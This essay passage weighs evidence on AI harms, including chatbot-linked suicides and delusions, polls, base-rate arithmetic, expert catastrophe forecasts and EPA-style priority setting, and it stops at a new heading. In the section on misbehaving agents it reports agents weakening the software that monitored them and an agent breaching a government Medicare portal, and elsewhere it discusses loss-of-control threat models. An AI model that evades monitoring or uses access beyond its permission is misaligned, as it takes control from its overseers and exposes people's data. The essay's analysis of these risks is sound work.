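News reports, the source of most database entries, have the same weakness. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of such reports, found that suicidal thoughts and behaviour were the most common outcome. It cautions that claims of dependence on the chatbot came from journalists and relatives, not from clinical measurement. A death appears in these records only if someone reads the chat history, thinks it mattered and tells a lawyer or reporter.

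### What adults, parents and teenagers tell pollsters

By June 2025, eight months after Garcia's suit, the polling company YouGov was asking Americans how concerned they were that AI might worsen mental health, a subject missing from Pew's 2024 list. YouGov's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems* reports that the share of American adults who were very concerned rose from 35% in June 2025 to 43% in spring 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 29% to 45%. The question covers any way AI might worsen mental health, so the 43% includes people who were not thinking of suicide or delusions.

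Pew's latest poll on the subject, of 3,488 adults in June 2026, asked whether chatbots do more to help or to hurt people who use them for support. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 36% said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for depression, 17% said they do more to help, and a third were unsure. Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic about loneliness, with 49% saying chatbots do more to hurt, although they use chatbots for emotional support more than older people do.

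People answered differently about their own experience in two other polls, Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026) and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

| Question | Help | Hurt | Neither | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on people who use chatbots for loneliness (Kikuchi and colleagues, June) | 19% | 39% | 14% | 27% not sure |
| Effect on your own loneliness (Verasight, May) | 10% | 5% | 45% | 40% never used one |
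| Effect on your own happiness (Pew Research Center, February) | 8% | 5% | 36% | 51% don't use them |

Americans may be judging other users by the cases in the news. But polls of users would almost completely miss a rare, severe harm, because people who have died cannot answer and someone whose chatbot agrees with their delusions may well say that it helps.

Parents are warier still. *Mental health chatbots for kids?* (Powell, 2026) reports on a November 2025 survey of 572 parents, published last month in *JAMA Pediatrics*, in which 76% were uncomfortable with AI-led therapy for their children. Their main concern was the accuracy of diagnoses. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that only 18% of parents of teenagers would accept their child getting emotional support from a chatbot, the only use that a majority rejected. Parents also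 underestimate their teenagers' chatbot use, since 51% thought their teenager used chatbots and 64% of teenagers said they did.

Pollsters have mostly asked young people about their use of AI, and the results depend heavily on the wording. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 12% of those aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. The Washington Times (2026) reported a RAND survey in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had sought help from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. In the Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, nearly three in five students had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. That wording could include students who felt lonely but were using AI for homework, and the charity surveyed only schools enrolled in its own programmes.

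The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. If that rate applied to all of the roughly 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17, about 3 million would say the same. The public record contains a few dozen cases. It surely misses many, but some respondents probably also counted a clumsy reply or a role-play as encouragement, or misread the question.

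### How many users show signs of crisis

The best-known exposure figures come from OpenAI, which faces lawsuits. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, though the two groups overlap. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so these shares correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* gives a newer total of over 900 million weekly users, which would raise the first number to about 1.35 million if the share had not changed. The article attributes much of what remains unknown to company secrecy.

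To make such an estimate, a company writes definitions of the signs, runs software over real conversations to flag those that match, and has clinicians review the definitions. Because the signs are rare, small errors matter a lot. Suppose that 0.10% of users truly show suicidal intent, and that the software catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. The flagged share is then

0.10% × 0.80 + 99.90% × 0.07% = 0.15%

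and nearly half of the people flagged are false alarms, even though the software judges more than 99.9% of users correctly. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and warns that its estimates may change materially.

The weekly figure of 0.15% also doesn't show whether ChatGPT's users are worse off than other people. In the US government's survey of drug use and health, about 1.4% of adults report having made a suicide plan in the past year. If the same ChatGPT users showed the signs every week, the yearly figure would also be 0.15%. If different users showed them each week, it would be 52 times as high, or 7.8%. The survey's 1.4% lies between these two figures.

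Estimates of how many people turn to chatbots for this purpose vary just as widely. In Pew Research Center's February poll, 10% of adults had ever used them for emotional support. KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, found that 16% had sought mental health information from AI in the past year. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, 35.3% of respondents discussed or managed mental health concerns with AI in a typical week. People who do this weekly cannot outnumber those who have ever done it, so the surveys' questions or samples must differ considerably.

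### The deaths to expect if chatbots had no effect

About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. Suppose that a chatbot has 100 million American users, that their risk is the same as everyone else's, and that the chatbot makes no difference to any of them. The expected number of deaths among its users is

100,000,000 × 14 / 100,000 = 14,000 a year

or about 270 a week. Many of these people would have used the chatbot in their last days simply because they used it every week, and some would have told it how they felt. Reporters could find distressing chat histories all year round although the chatbot had not changed the total by a single death.

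If the chatbot instead raised or lowered the risk by 5%, 700 more or fewer people would die each year. Lawyers would find similar cases either way, and no database could list the people who survived because a chatbot persuaded them to call a friend. National statistics would not show which had happened either, because about 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year and that total has changed by more than 1,000 from one year to the next.

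For the same reason, a short list of cases is not evidence that chatbots are safe. Five lawsuits over suicides would be consistent with chatbots causing thousands of extra deaths or none. The number of suicides to expect among users also depends on who they are. People who confide despair to a chatbot are at much higher risk than average, while people who use one for spreadsheets may be at lower risk.

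Delusions have a base rate too. Pooled international studies find roughly 27 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year, which would be roughly 27,000 a year among the same 100 million users. A chatbot could still have made some of those cases worse, and a chat history in which it agrees with a delusion is good evidence that it responded badly. The company should fix that even if a better answer would not have changed the outcome.

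### Comparing users with similar people

The simplest comparison is between users and non-users. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people published in January 2026, daily users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Because odds differ from probabilities, this would mean a rate of about 24.5% among daily users if the rate among other people were 20%.

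There is decent evidence that depression leads people to chatbots, so this gap could exist even if chatbots were harmless. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* found that people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 71% higher odds of using AI for mental health support. The review of adolescents cites a longitudinal study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on generative AI. The Jed Foundation's survey linked using AI in distress with past suicidal thoughts and attempts, but its research head, Kayla Anderson, told NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that it was unclear which led to the other. In the same report, the psychologist Anne Maheux said preliminary data suggested that the effect ran in both directions.

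*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) came closer to isolating an effect. The researchers followed Reddit users for a year before and a year after they first mentioned talking to an AI companion, and compared the changes with those in matched users who had seemed about equally likely to take one up. If depressive language rose from 4% to 7% of posts among companion users and from 4% to 5% among the others (invented figures), the estimated effect would be 3 − 1 = 2 percentage points. In the actual data, companion users came to write more about other people, but also expressed more grief, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts.

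The method assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the companion. The rise in grief makes that doubtful, because people may look for a companion just after a death or a break-up. Matching on earlier posts cannot correct for an event that happened after those posts.

### Trials and product changes

Random assignment removes that problem, and some trials so far have had encouraging results. In March 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built. They randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to either get access to it or join a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms among the depressed participants who used it had fallen by 51% on average, clearly more than on the waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in, whereas people usually use ChatGPT without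 such supervision. In experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, also published in 2025, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, at least in the short term.

In a four-week trial of 981 people by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. The researchers randomised the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how long to talk, so the result on heavy use is another correlation. A companion analysis of more than 3 million conversations also linked prolonged daily use with dependence, and brief use with better well-being.

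None of these trials could have detected an effect on suicide. At the general population's suicide rate, about 0.002 suicides would be expected among 210 people in four weeks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% change in risk over a year, a trial would need about 2.8 million people in each group. A company that releases a model update to some users before others has groups of that size, but it would also need to link accounts to death records, with strict privacy protection, to know which users died.

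Changes to a product offer another test, but the results so far cover only the model's responses. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut the share of unsatisfactory responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. Clinicians who graded responses to hard examples counted 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. The announcement has no figures on what happened to users afterwards.

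Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, which created a natural experiment. But if a million American teenagers lost access, and their suicide rate was 10 per 100,000, about 100 of them would die in an ordinary year, and chance alone could move that number up or down by 20. Even if the ban prevented one death in ten, a comparison of the years before and after would probably miss it. Emergency visits for self-harm are far more common than deaths, so researchers would have a better chance of detecting an effect on those visits if they could tell which patients had used the service.

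## Loss of control and mass-casualty attacks

No AI system is known to have permanently escaped human control, and no terrorist is known to have killed large numbers of people with a weapon built with help from AI. Researchers can compare these largest fears about AI only with experts' guesses, the few years so far without such a disaster, and some much smaller events.

### What pollsters asked in 2026

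In mid-September 2026, the research firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults for Politico about the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate. The press rounded the 63% total up to two-thirds. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

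The question was about likelihood, so "terrified" is Landymore's inference. In the same poll 48% wanted to pause AI development, so at least 15% of respondents saw a moderate risk or worse but did not choose a pause. Taken literally, the "almost certain" answers mean that one American in six expects AI to destroy humanity, but some respondents may have meant only that a risk almost certainly exists.

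Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When pollsters asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Misuse therefore worries more Americans than loss of control does, although "harm to humanity" is vague enough to include surveillance or fraud.

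Few pollsters ask about weapons directly. In a September 2025 poll commissioned by Demand Progress, an American campaign group, 63% agreed that AI could be used dangerously in the next few years. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) lists the question's examples, which range from biological and nuclear weapons to "blackmailing users". The FBI already receives AI-linked extortion complaints, so a respondent could reasonably agree without believing that AI will help anyone build such weapons.

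In the October poll from AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, 64% of 2,140 adults said AI is developing too fast (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. The poll did not ask about catastrophe. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed a Minnesota truck driver who mainly feared losing his job to self-driving trucks but also brought up the *Terminator* films. Someone like him could answer "too fast" because he fears for his job or because he fears AI like that in the films.

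Most voters in a recent poll who thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct did not rank it among their top issues. Of the 3,008 registered voters polled in May and June, 27% said extinction was likely, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that a quarter of all voters held the first view without ranking the issue, which leaves about 2% who did both. Some of these voters may think extinction is far off or that no politician can prevent it. Others may not have thought about the question before the pollster asked it. By contrast, the German public surveyed by Brauner and colleagues rated the destruction of humanity unlikely but fairly risky.

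In November 2023, 43% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth" (YouGov, 2023). Since 2023, the share has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups live with the same AI systems, so politics probably explains part of the difference. President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction.

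### How far apart the experts are

The most quoted expert figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. One version of the question asked for the probability, with no date set, that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 1,321 researchers who answered that version, so a minority must have given very high numbers.

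Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the survey. He argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such questions promote the idea that AI threatens human existence. The survey's organisers reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that four versions of the question gave similar answers, with a median of 5% for three and 10% for the other. That addresses the worry that one phrase distorted the result, but not Dietterich's objection, because all four versions asked about extinction or something like it. Roughly one in seven of the 20,000 or so researchers invited responded, and nobody knows what the rest think. Self-selection can greatly affect the estimates. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject, for example, gave a mean of 50.5% for nearly the same question before the event began.

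In two newer studies, participants judged risks over a fixed period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey, conducted in May and June, of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over five years, assuming that nobody took new precautions. The experts gave their estimates anonymously, read each other's reasons and could then revise.

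| Experts | Outcome | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow AI progress | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years because of AI | 2030 | 0.08% |
| The same, rapid AI progress | The same | 2030 | 1% |
| The same, slow AI progress | The same | 2100 | 2% |
| The same, rapid AI progress | The same | 2100 | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |
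| Saeri and colleagues, "dangerous capabilities" only | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable damage to society | 2030 | 21.5% |

The estimates for 2030 run from 0.08% to 21.5%, mostly because they define a catastrophe differently. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, whereas a computer failure that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would qualify under the definition that Saeri and colleagues used. Their experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. The risks overlap heavily, so the combined chance implied by the estimates is lower, but it can't be below 21.5%, the highest estimate for a single risk.

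The public was less alarmed than the experts about the smaller event, giving it a median probability of 35%, against the experts' 62% and the superforecasters' 70%. For extinction, some individual researchers give probabilities much higher than any of the averages. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites an estimate of about 50%, with no date, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Because experts differ this much, whether a poll shows the public disagreeing with "the experts" depends largely on which experts the writer has picked.

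### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Critics of these warnings often say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, such as biased decisions. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in a 2025 paper through three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or its benefits.

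The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it but no less concerned about present harms. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports that present harms remained the greater concern even among people who had read the warnings. This fits the German ratings, in which respondents rated criminal misuse as riskier than the destruction of humanity. It also limits how much of the public's concern dread can explain, since people ranked extinction below biased software even though extinction is about as dreadful as a hazard can be.

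The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, that people have a fixed amount of concern to share out. They are weaker evidence about legislators and newspapers, whose time is limited. A parliamentary committee that spends a month on extinction can't spend that month on fraud, even if its members remain concerned about both.

The Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI regulation, studied which warnings make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. This forced choice prevents people from rating everything as important, as more than nine in ten did in the Turing survey on deepfakes.

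Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, and existential risk came last overall, though it was fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers outside their own experience, but they did not test these explanations. Three messages per theme is also a small sample of what a campaigner could say, and one badly received message pulled down the average for mental health. The method gives only relative scores, so last place does not mean the warnings had no effect.

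The test also predates the events of 2026. In late 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues saw no strong evidence that concern about extinction was growing, but YouGov's figures for liberals now provide some evidence that it is.

### What an empty record shows

ChatGPT appeared four years ago, and no AI catastrophe has happened since. Suppose that the probability of one is p in every year and that the years are independent. The probability of four quiet years is then (1 − p)^4. At 95% confidence, the record rules out only those values of p that would produce four quiet years less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives is

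p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) = 0.53

or 53% a year. This doesn't mean that 53% is a sensible estimate, and a probability of zero fits the record perfectly. It means that the quiet years, taken alone, cannot exclude a yearly risk so high that a catastrophe would be more likely than not every year. Ten quiet years would lower the limit to 26%, and bringing it down to 1% would take about 300. Self-driving fleets face the same arithmetic, but a company can put more cars on the road and collect the miles it needs in a few years. There is only one world in which to wait for an AI catastrophe.

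The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, which is hard to believe of a technology that has changed so much since 2022. If the expected number of catastrophes per year instead starts at λ and doubles annually, the total over four years is λ + 2λ + 4λ + 8λ = 15λ. Four years without a catastrophe are compatible with a total of up to about 3, because the probability of seeing none would then be e^−3, or about 0.05. λ could therefore have been as high as 0.2. The four-year record then excludes almost nothing about the fifth year, when the expected number could be as high as 16 × 0.2 = 3.2, which corresponds to a 96% probability of at least one catastrophe.

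The danger might also be recent. Some forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that AI had only now reached a dangerous level. If they are right, earlier years are no evidence about the present risk, and with only one relevant year the upper limit on the annual risk is 95%. Better defences could also accompany growing capability and might reduce the risk, which would make the quiet years more reassuring than the constant-rate calculation implies. Human extinction could never appear in the record, because nobody would be left to write it down.

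### Misbehaving agents and software flaws

Smaller incidents have happened, mostly involving agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. Fortune reported that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. ABC News described two further cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them. OpenAI thought this might be a "benign" excess of persistence but had no explanation it found satisfactory.

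The OpenAI agent that breached an Australian government website in June got into a portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age, an Australian technology publication. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Until the government found out, whether this kind of incident was reported depended on the company responsible.

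There is a much fuller record of software flaws, which attackers use to break into systems. The French technology site Clubic reported that organisations had registered more than 100,000 of them in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck, a security firm, attributes most of the rise to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which implies about 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026, against fewer than 700 the year before. The harm need not have doubled too, because attackers can use a flaw once or against thousands of victims.

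### Are these events precursors?

Engineers investigate near misses because the same faults often cause accidents. On this view, an agent that oversteps its instructions in a minor matter already has the fault that could cause serious harm and lacks only the ability and access, both of which are growing. The recorded incidents also resemble what forecasters expect. Those surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute most often named cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure as the likely source of a major AI-driven disaster.

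Sceptics can reply that a takeover would require an AI system to pursue its own goal for a long time against human resistance, which an agent too eager to finish its task has not done. People also found and stopped these cases, which counts in favour of the safeguards. OpenAI published the 19 cases without the number of tasks its agents attempted, so readers can't calculate how often such cases occur. Other companies may look better only because they publish less. In cybersecurity, defenders can fix the flaws they find before attackers do, so a surge in recorded flaws could accompany an improvement in safety.

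A supposed precursor is evidence of danger only to the extent that it is more likely if the danger is real than if it is not. As an invented example, suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. They expect to see misbehaving agents with 90% probability if it will and 60% if it won't, since software often misbehaves. Seeing misbehaviour multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and raises the 5% to about 7%. Seeing none would have multiplied the odds by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and lowered the 5% to about 1.3%. This is why worried people and sceptics can look at the same 19 cases and both roughly keep their views.

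For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, researchers asked sceptics and worried experts which developments by 2030 would change their estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The typical pair of sceptic and worried expert differed by 22.7 percentage points, and one of the best indicators proposed would be expected to narrow that gap by about 1.2 points.

The case for treating these events as precursors is strongest for cyberattacks, because a large attack would use the same kinds of flaws as a small one and attackers are already exploiting more of them. The link to loss of control is more speculative, and the events have little bearing on biological weapons. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents expected lesser disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. If that happened, people who treated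 the incidents as precursors could have been right about the danger even though no catastrophe followed.

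## What a mismatch implies for setting priorities

Governments have to divide their budgets between fraud that costs people money today and catastrophes that may never happen, and they cannot wait for forecasters to agree. When public fears don't match recorded harms, officials need some rule for deciding which to prioritize. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced this problem with pollution in the 1980s, and its staff tried to solve it by ranking the risks themselves.

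### An agency compares its risks with its efforts

In 1986 Lee Thomas, then head of the EPA, asked for a comparison of the risks from every major environmental problem. About 75 managers and experts spent nine months producing *Unfinished Business* (1987). Morgenstern (1987), who directed the agency's policy office, described the method in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*. The staff divided the field into 31 problems, such as pesticide residues on food and abandoned hazardous-waste sites. Separate groups ranked the problems by cancer risk, other illness, damage to ecosystems and "welfare" losses such as damage to materials. They did not try to combine the four rankings.

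The staff deliberately left out how easy each risk was to reduce, what benefits came with it and what the law required. They also ignored whether people had accepted the risk voluntarily and whether it was shared fairly.

They relied on judgement more than they had expected to. The agency had reasonably good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants and little or none on hundreds, perhaps thousands, of others. Nobody knew whether those 30 were the worst or only the first to be studied. Anyone who ranks AI harms by their entries in an incident database also has to guess whether the recorded harms are the worst ones.

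In a 1987 article in the agency's magazine, EPA Journal, Frederick Allen, a task force member, compared the task force's rankings with Roper Organization polls.

| Problem | Public's ranking, out of 15 | Experts' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical waste disposal | 1st | Medium to low |
| Chemical plant accidents | 3rd | Medium to low |
| Outdoor air pollution | 4th | High to medium |
| Indoor air pollution | 10th | High for health |
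| Global warming | 15th | High for ecosystems and welfare |

The agency's effort followed the public's ranking more closely than the experts'. It worked hard on waste sites and underground storage tanks but did little about radon in homes or global warming.

Allen thought the public lacked information, but also that it had answered a different question. Hazardous waste was a serious danger in certain places, but few people lived near enough to be at risk. The public seemed to know this. In the Roper polls, 76% called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" problem, but only 16% thought any toxic waste was close enough to threaten their own health. Allen suggested that global warming came last because its effects were far off, it had no obvious culprit and few people had heard much about it. Officials who had followed the 1980s polls and given global warming a low priority would have made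 a bad mistake.

Thomas's successor, William Reilly, asked a panel of outside scientists to review the study, which led to the EPA Science Advisory Board's *Reducing Risk* (1990). According to EPA Journal (1991), Reilly used its release to start a national debate about whether Congress and the agency should set priorities by comparing risks. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, pointed out that the agency had little freedom to shift its money because a dozen or so environmental laws each set their own standards. People who wanted a cost-benefit test for every environmental protection later used the study to argue for one, although its experts had not estimated the cost of reducing any of the risks.

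### Whose judgement should guide policy

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that fears out of proportion to the danger often have a social cause. Their paper starts from the well-known tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A frightening story gives people an example, and the more they repeat it, the easier it is to recall.

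The process keeps going because people who know little about a danger reasonably rely on others who seem convinced, and people who have doubts keep quiet to avoid disapproval. Kuran and Sunstein called the result an availability cascade, and called activists, companies or officials who try to start one "availability entrepreneurs".

One of Kuran and Sunstein's main examples was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, around a buried chemical dump. Public alarm about it helped produce the federal programme for abandoned waste sites. The EPA put more effort into that programme than its experts' ranking of risks would suggest. Kuran and Sunstein wanted to shield civil servants from sudden mass demands and to publish scientific information about risks where anyone could look it up. They also accepted that campaigns often do good by ending public apathy about a real problem.

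Sunstein later added a second explanation, "probability neglect", the tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and ignore how likely it is. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee had asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of a painful electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1% chance and $10 for a 99% chance, compared with $1 and $18 for the same chances of losing $20. Sunstein (2006) argued in *Misfearing* that limited reasoning makes people neglect some serious dangers as well as fear some trivial ones, so it could explain mismatches in both directions.

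Paul Slovic, whose research on dread had found sense as well as error in lay judgements, joined the legal scholar Dan Kahan and other colleagues in criticising Sunstein's case for leaving risk policy to experts in *Fear of Democracy* (2006). Kahan developed the objection further in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*. Sunstein sees emotion as a crude substitute for calculation, whereas Kahan argues that it can be how people perceive a threat to something they value, as grief is the fitting response to the death of someone they love. A count of deaths or dollars leaves out whether the victims consented, who profited and what it means for a society to tolerate the danger.

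Sunstein replied that these cultural differences are largely a product of limited reasoning. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that nobody committed to democracy can simply dismiss the public's view of a risk on that ground. But Kahan and colleagues had earlier conceded that the best defence of expert cost-benefit analysis might be that it keeps the law out of a divisive fight over whose values the state endorses.

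### The two views applied to AI

Cascades have occurred among people who write about AI. Several publications called one editor's blog post on deepfake fraud a "study", and a headline about a surge in AI-made abuse images reached a Senate press release before anybody knew that most of the reports came from Amazon's scans. Fear of disapproval probably slowed the correction, since few people want to argue in public that figures on child abuse are too high. But although these figures spread, no poll shows that worry rose as a result, and Pachur's work on causes of death suggests that people discount much of what they read.

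Public alarm helped in South Korea, where press reports about fake nudes of students led to a police crackdown and many more recorded cases. An official insulated from public pressure might have looked at the few hundred cases recorded before then and done nothing.

Probability neglect seems a good explanation for the German survey's finding that ratings of risk and likelihood were almost unrelated. This was as true of academics who work on AI as of the public, so if neglect was the cause, letting such experts set priorities would not solve the problem. The ambiguity of the word "risky" may also explain the result.

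Sexual deepfakes are the strongest case for Slovic's view. The target did not consent, any benefit goes to the person who made the image, and the harm may involve no money, so a ranking by financial loss would put it near the bottom. Fairness also matters for jobs, if workers in their early twenties bear the losses from a technology whose gains go mostly to others.

The argument for letting public fear guide priorities is weaker for robotaxis. People who are afraid to ride in a self-driving car can refuse, so lack of consent isn't the problem, and Waymo's crash record gives their fear little support. They may dislike giving up control, but that is a reason to let them choose a human driver, not to spend public money making robotaxis even safer.

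Concern about human extinction has risen among American liberals since 2023 and hardly changed among conservatives. This fits both accounts, because Kahan would expect political values to shape people's fears, and Kuran and Sunstein allow for cascades that stay within one group. A better test would be to tell people the relevant figures and ask about their fears again some weeks later. If a fear shrinks, it rested at least partly on a factual mistake, and if it persists among people who accept the figures, it is more likely to reflect their values.

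The public has the better claim to decide how bad a harm is, including how much worse a lack of consent makes it. How often the harm happens and what prevents it are questions of evidence, and polls are little help in answering them. A single survey question about concern mixes the two kinds of judgement, so the resulting percentage can't be used to measure either.

### Harm averted per dollar

Even a perfect ranking of harms would not settle how to spend a budget. Morgenstern made this point about the EPA's study, arguing that money should go where it reduces risk most for its cost. A huge problem that nobody can reduce deserves research but not a large programme.

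Suppose officials have $30 million to spend against two kinds of AI fraud. Fake investment advisers cost victims $6 billion a year. Calls that clone a relative's voice to fake an emergency cost $200 million a year but worry people far more. The table gives invented estimates of how much loss each $10 million would prevent.

| Spending on one fraud | Loss averted, family calls | Loss averted, investment fraud |
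|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | $60m | $50m |
| Second $10 million | $40m | $20m |
| Third $10 million | $15m | $10m |

The best plan buys the three most effective blocks, which avert losses of $60 million, $50 million and $40 million. The calls therefore get $20 million and investment fraud gets $10 million, even though the calls, the more feared harm, cause one-thirtieth of the losses. This split averts $150 million in losses, compared with $115 million if all the money went to the calls and $80 million if it all went to investment fraud.

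Family-call fraud gets more money because it is cheaper to prevent, not because people fear it. The lower cost is plausible because a family can agree on a secret phrase for free and a victim who calls the relative learns the truth at once, while victims of investment fraud often refuse to believe a warning. But the result depends on the estimates. If the campaign against family calls worked only a third as well, its three blocks of spending would avert $20 million, $13 million and $5 million, and investment fraud would get $20 million instead. Trials of what works could therefore change the budget more than a better count of losses would.

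With a weight for each harm, the rule for the next dollar is to choose the harm i with the largest value of

wᵢ × (harm i averted by that dollar)

where w is how bad people judge a unit of that harm to be. This is where Slovic's values belong. If the first $10 million also spared 20,000 people a terrifying call in which nobody paid, and each of them would have given $1,000 to avoid it, the first block for family calls would be worth $80 million, not $60 million. The worry of people who never receive a call is a cost too, though accurate information might reduce it more cheaply than prevention would.

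A low count can also result from earlier spending. Morgenstern noted that river pollution from factories ranked low partly because the EPA had worked on it for years, and that cutting the effort might bring the pollution back. So the EPA's comparison could suggest where to spend more but not where to spend less. The same may be true of election deepfakes, so the small number found in 2024 is a poor reason for platforms to drop their rules against them.

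The same arithmetic works for a harm with no record, but the probability then comes from opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts estimated that, if AI progress is slow, there is a 0.08% chance of AI killing over a tenth of humanity by 2030, which comes to at least 640,000 expected deaths. If preventing a death is worth $13 million, roughly the figure the US Department of Transportation uses, a $1 billion programme pays for itself by averting 77 expected deaths, which means reducing the risk by about one part in 8,300. The experts' estimate for rapid progress is 1%, and at that level a reduction of about one part in 100,000 would be enough.

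People who take catastrophe seriously can therefore justify large budgets without thinking it likely. Sceptics reasonably object that almost any programme can claim an effect that small, and that a few years without a catastrophe could neither confirm nor refute the claim. Officials can partly guard against this problem by funding work with results they can check sooner, such as tests of whether a monitoring system catches planted misbehaviour.

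### Recorded harms that people rarely mention

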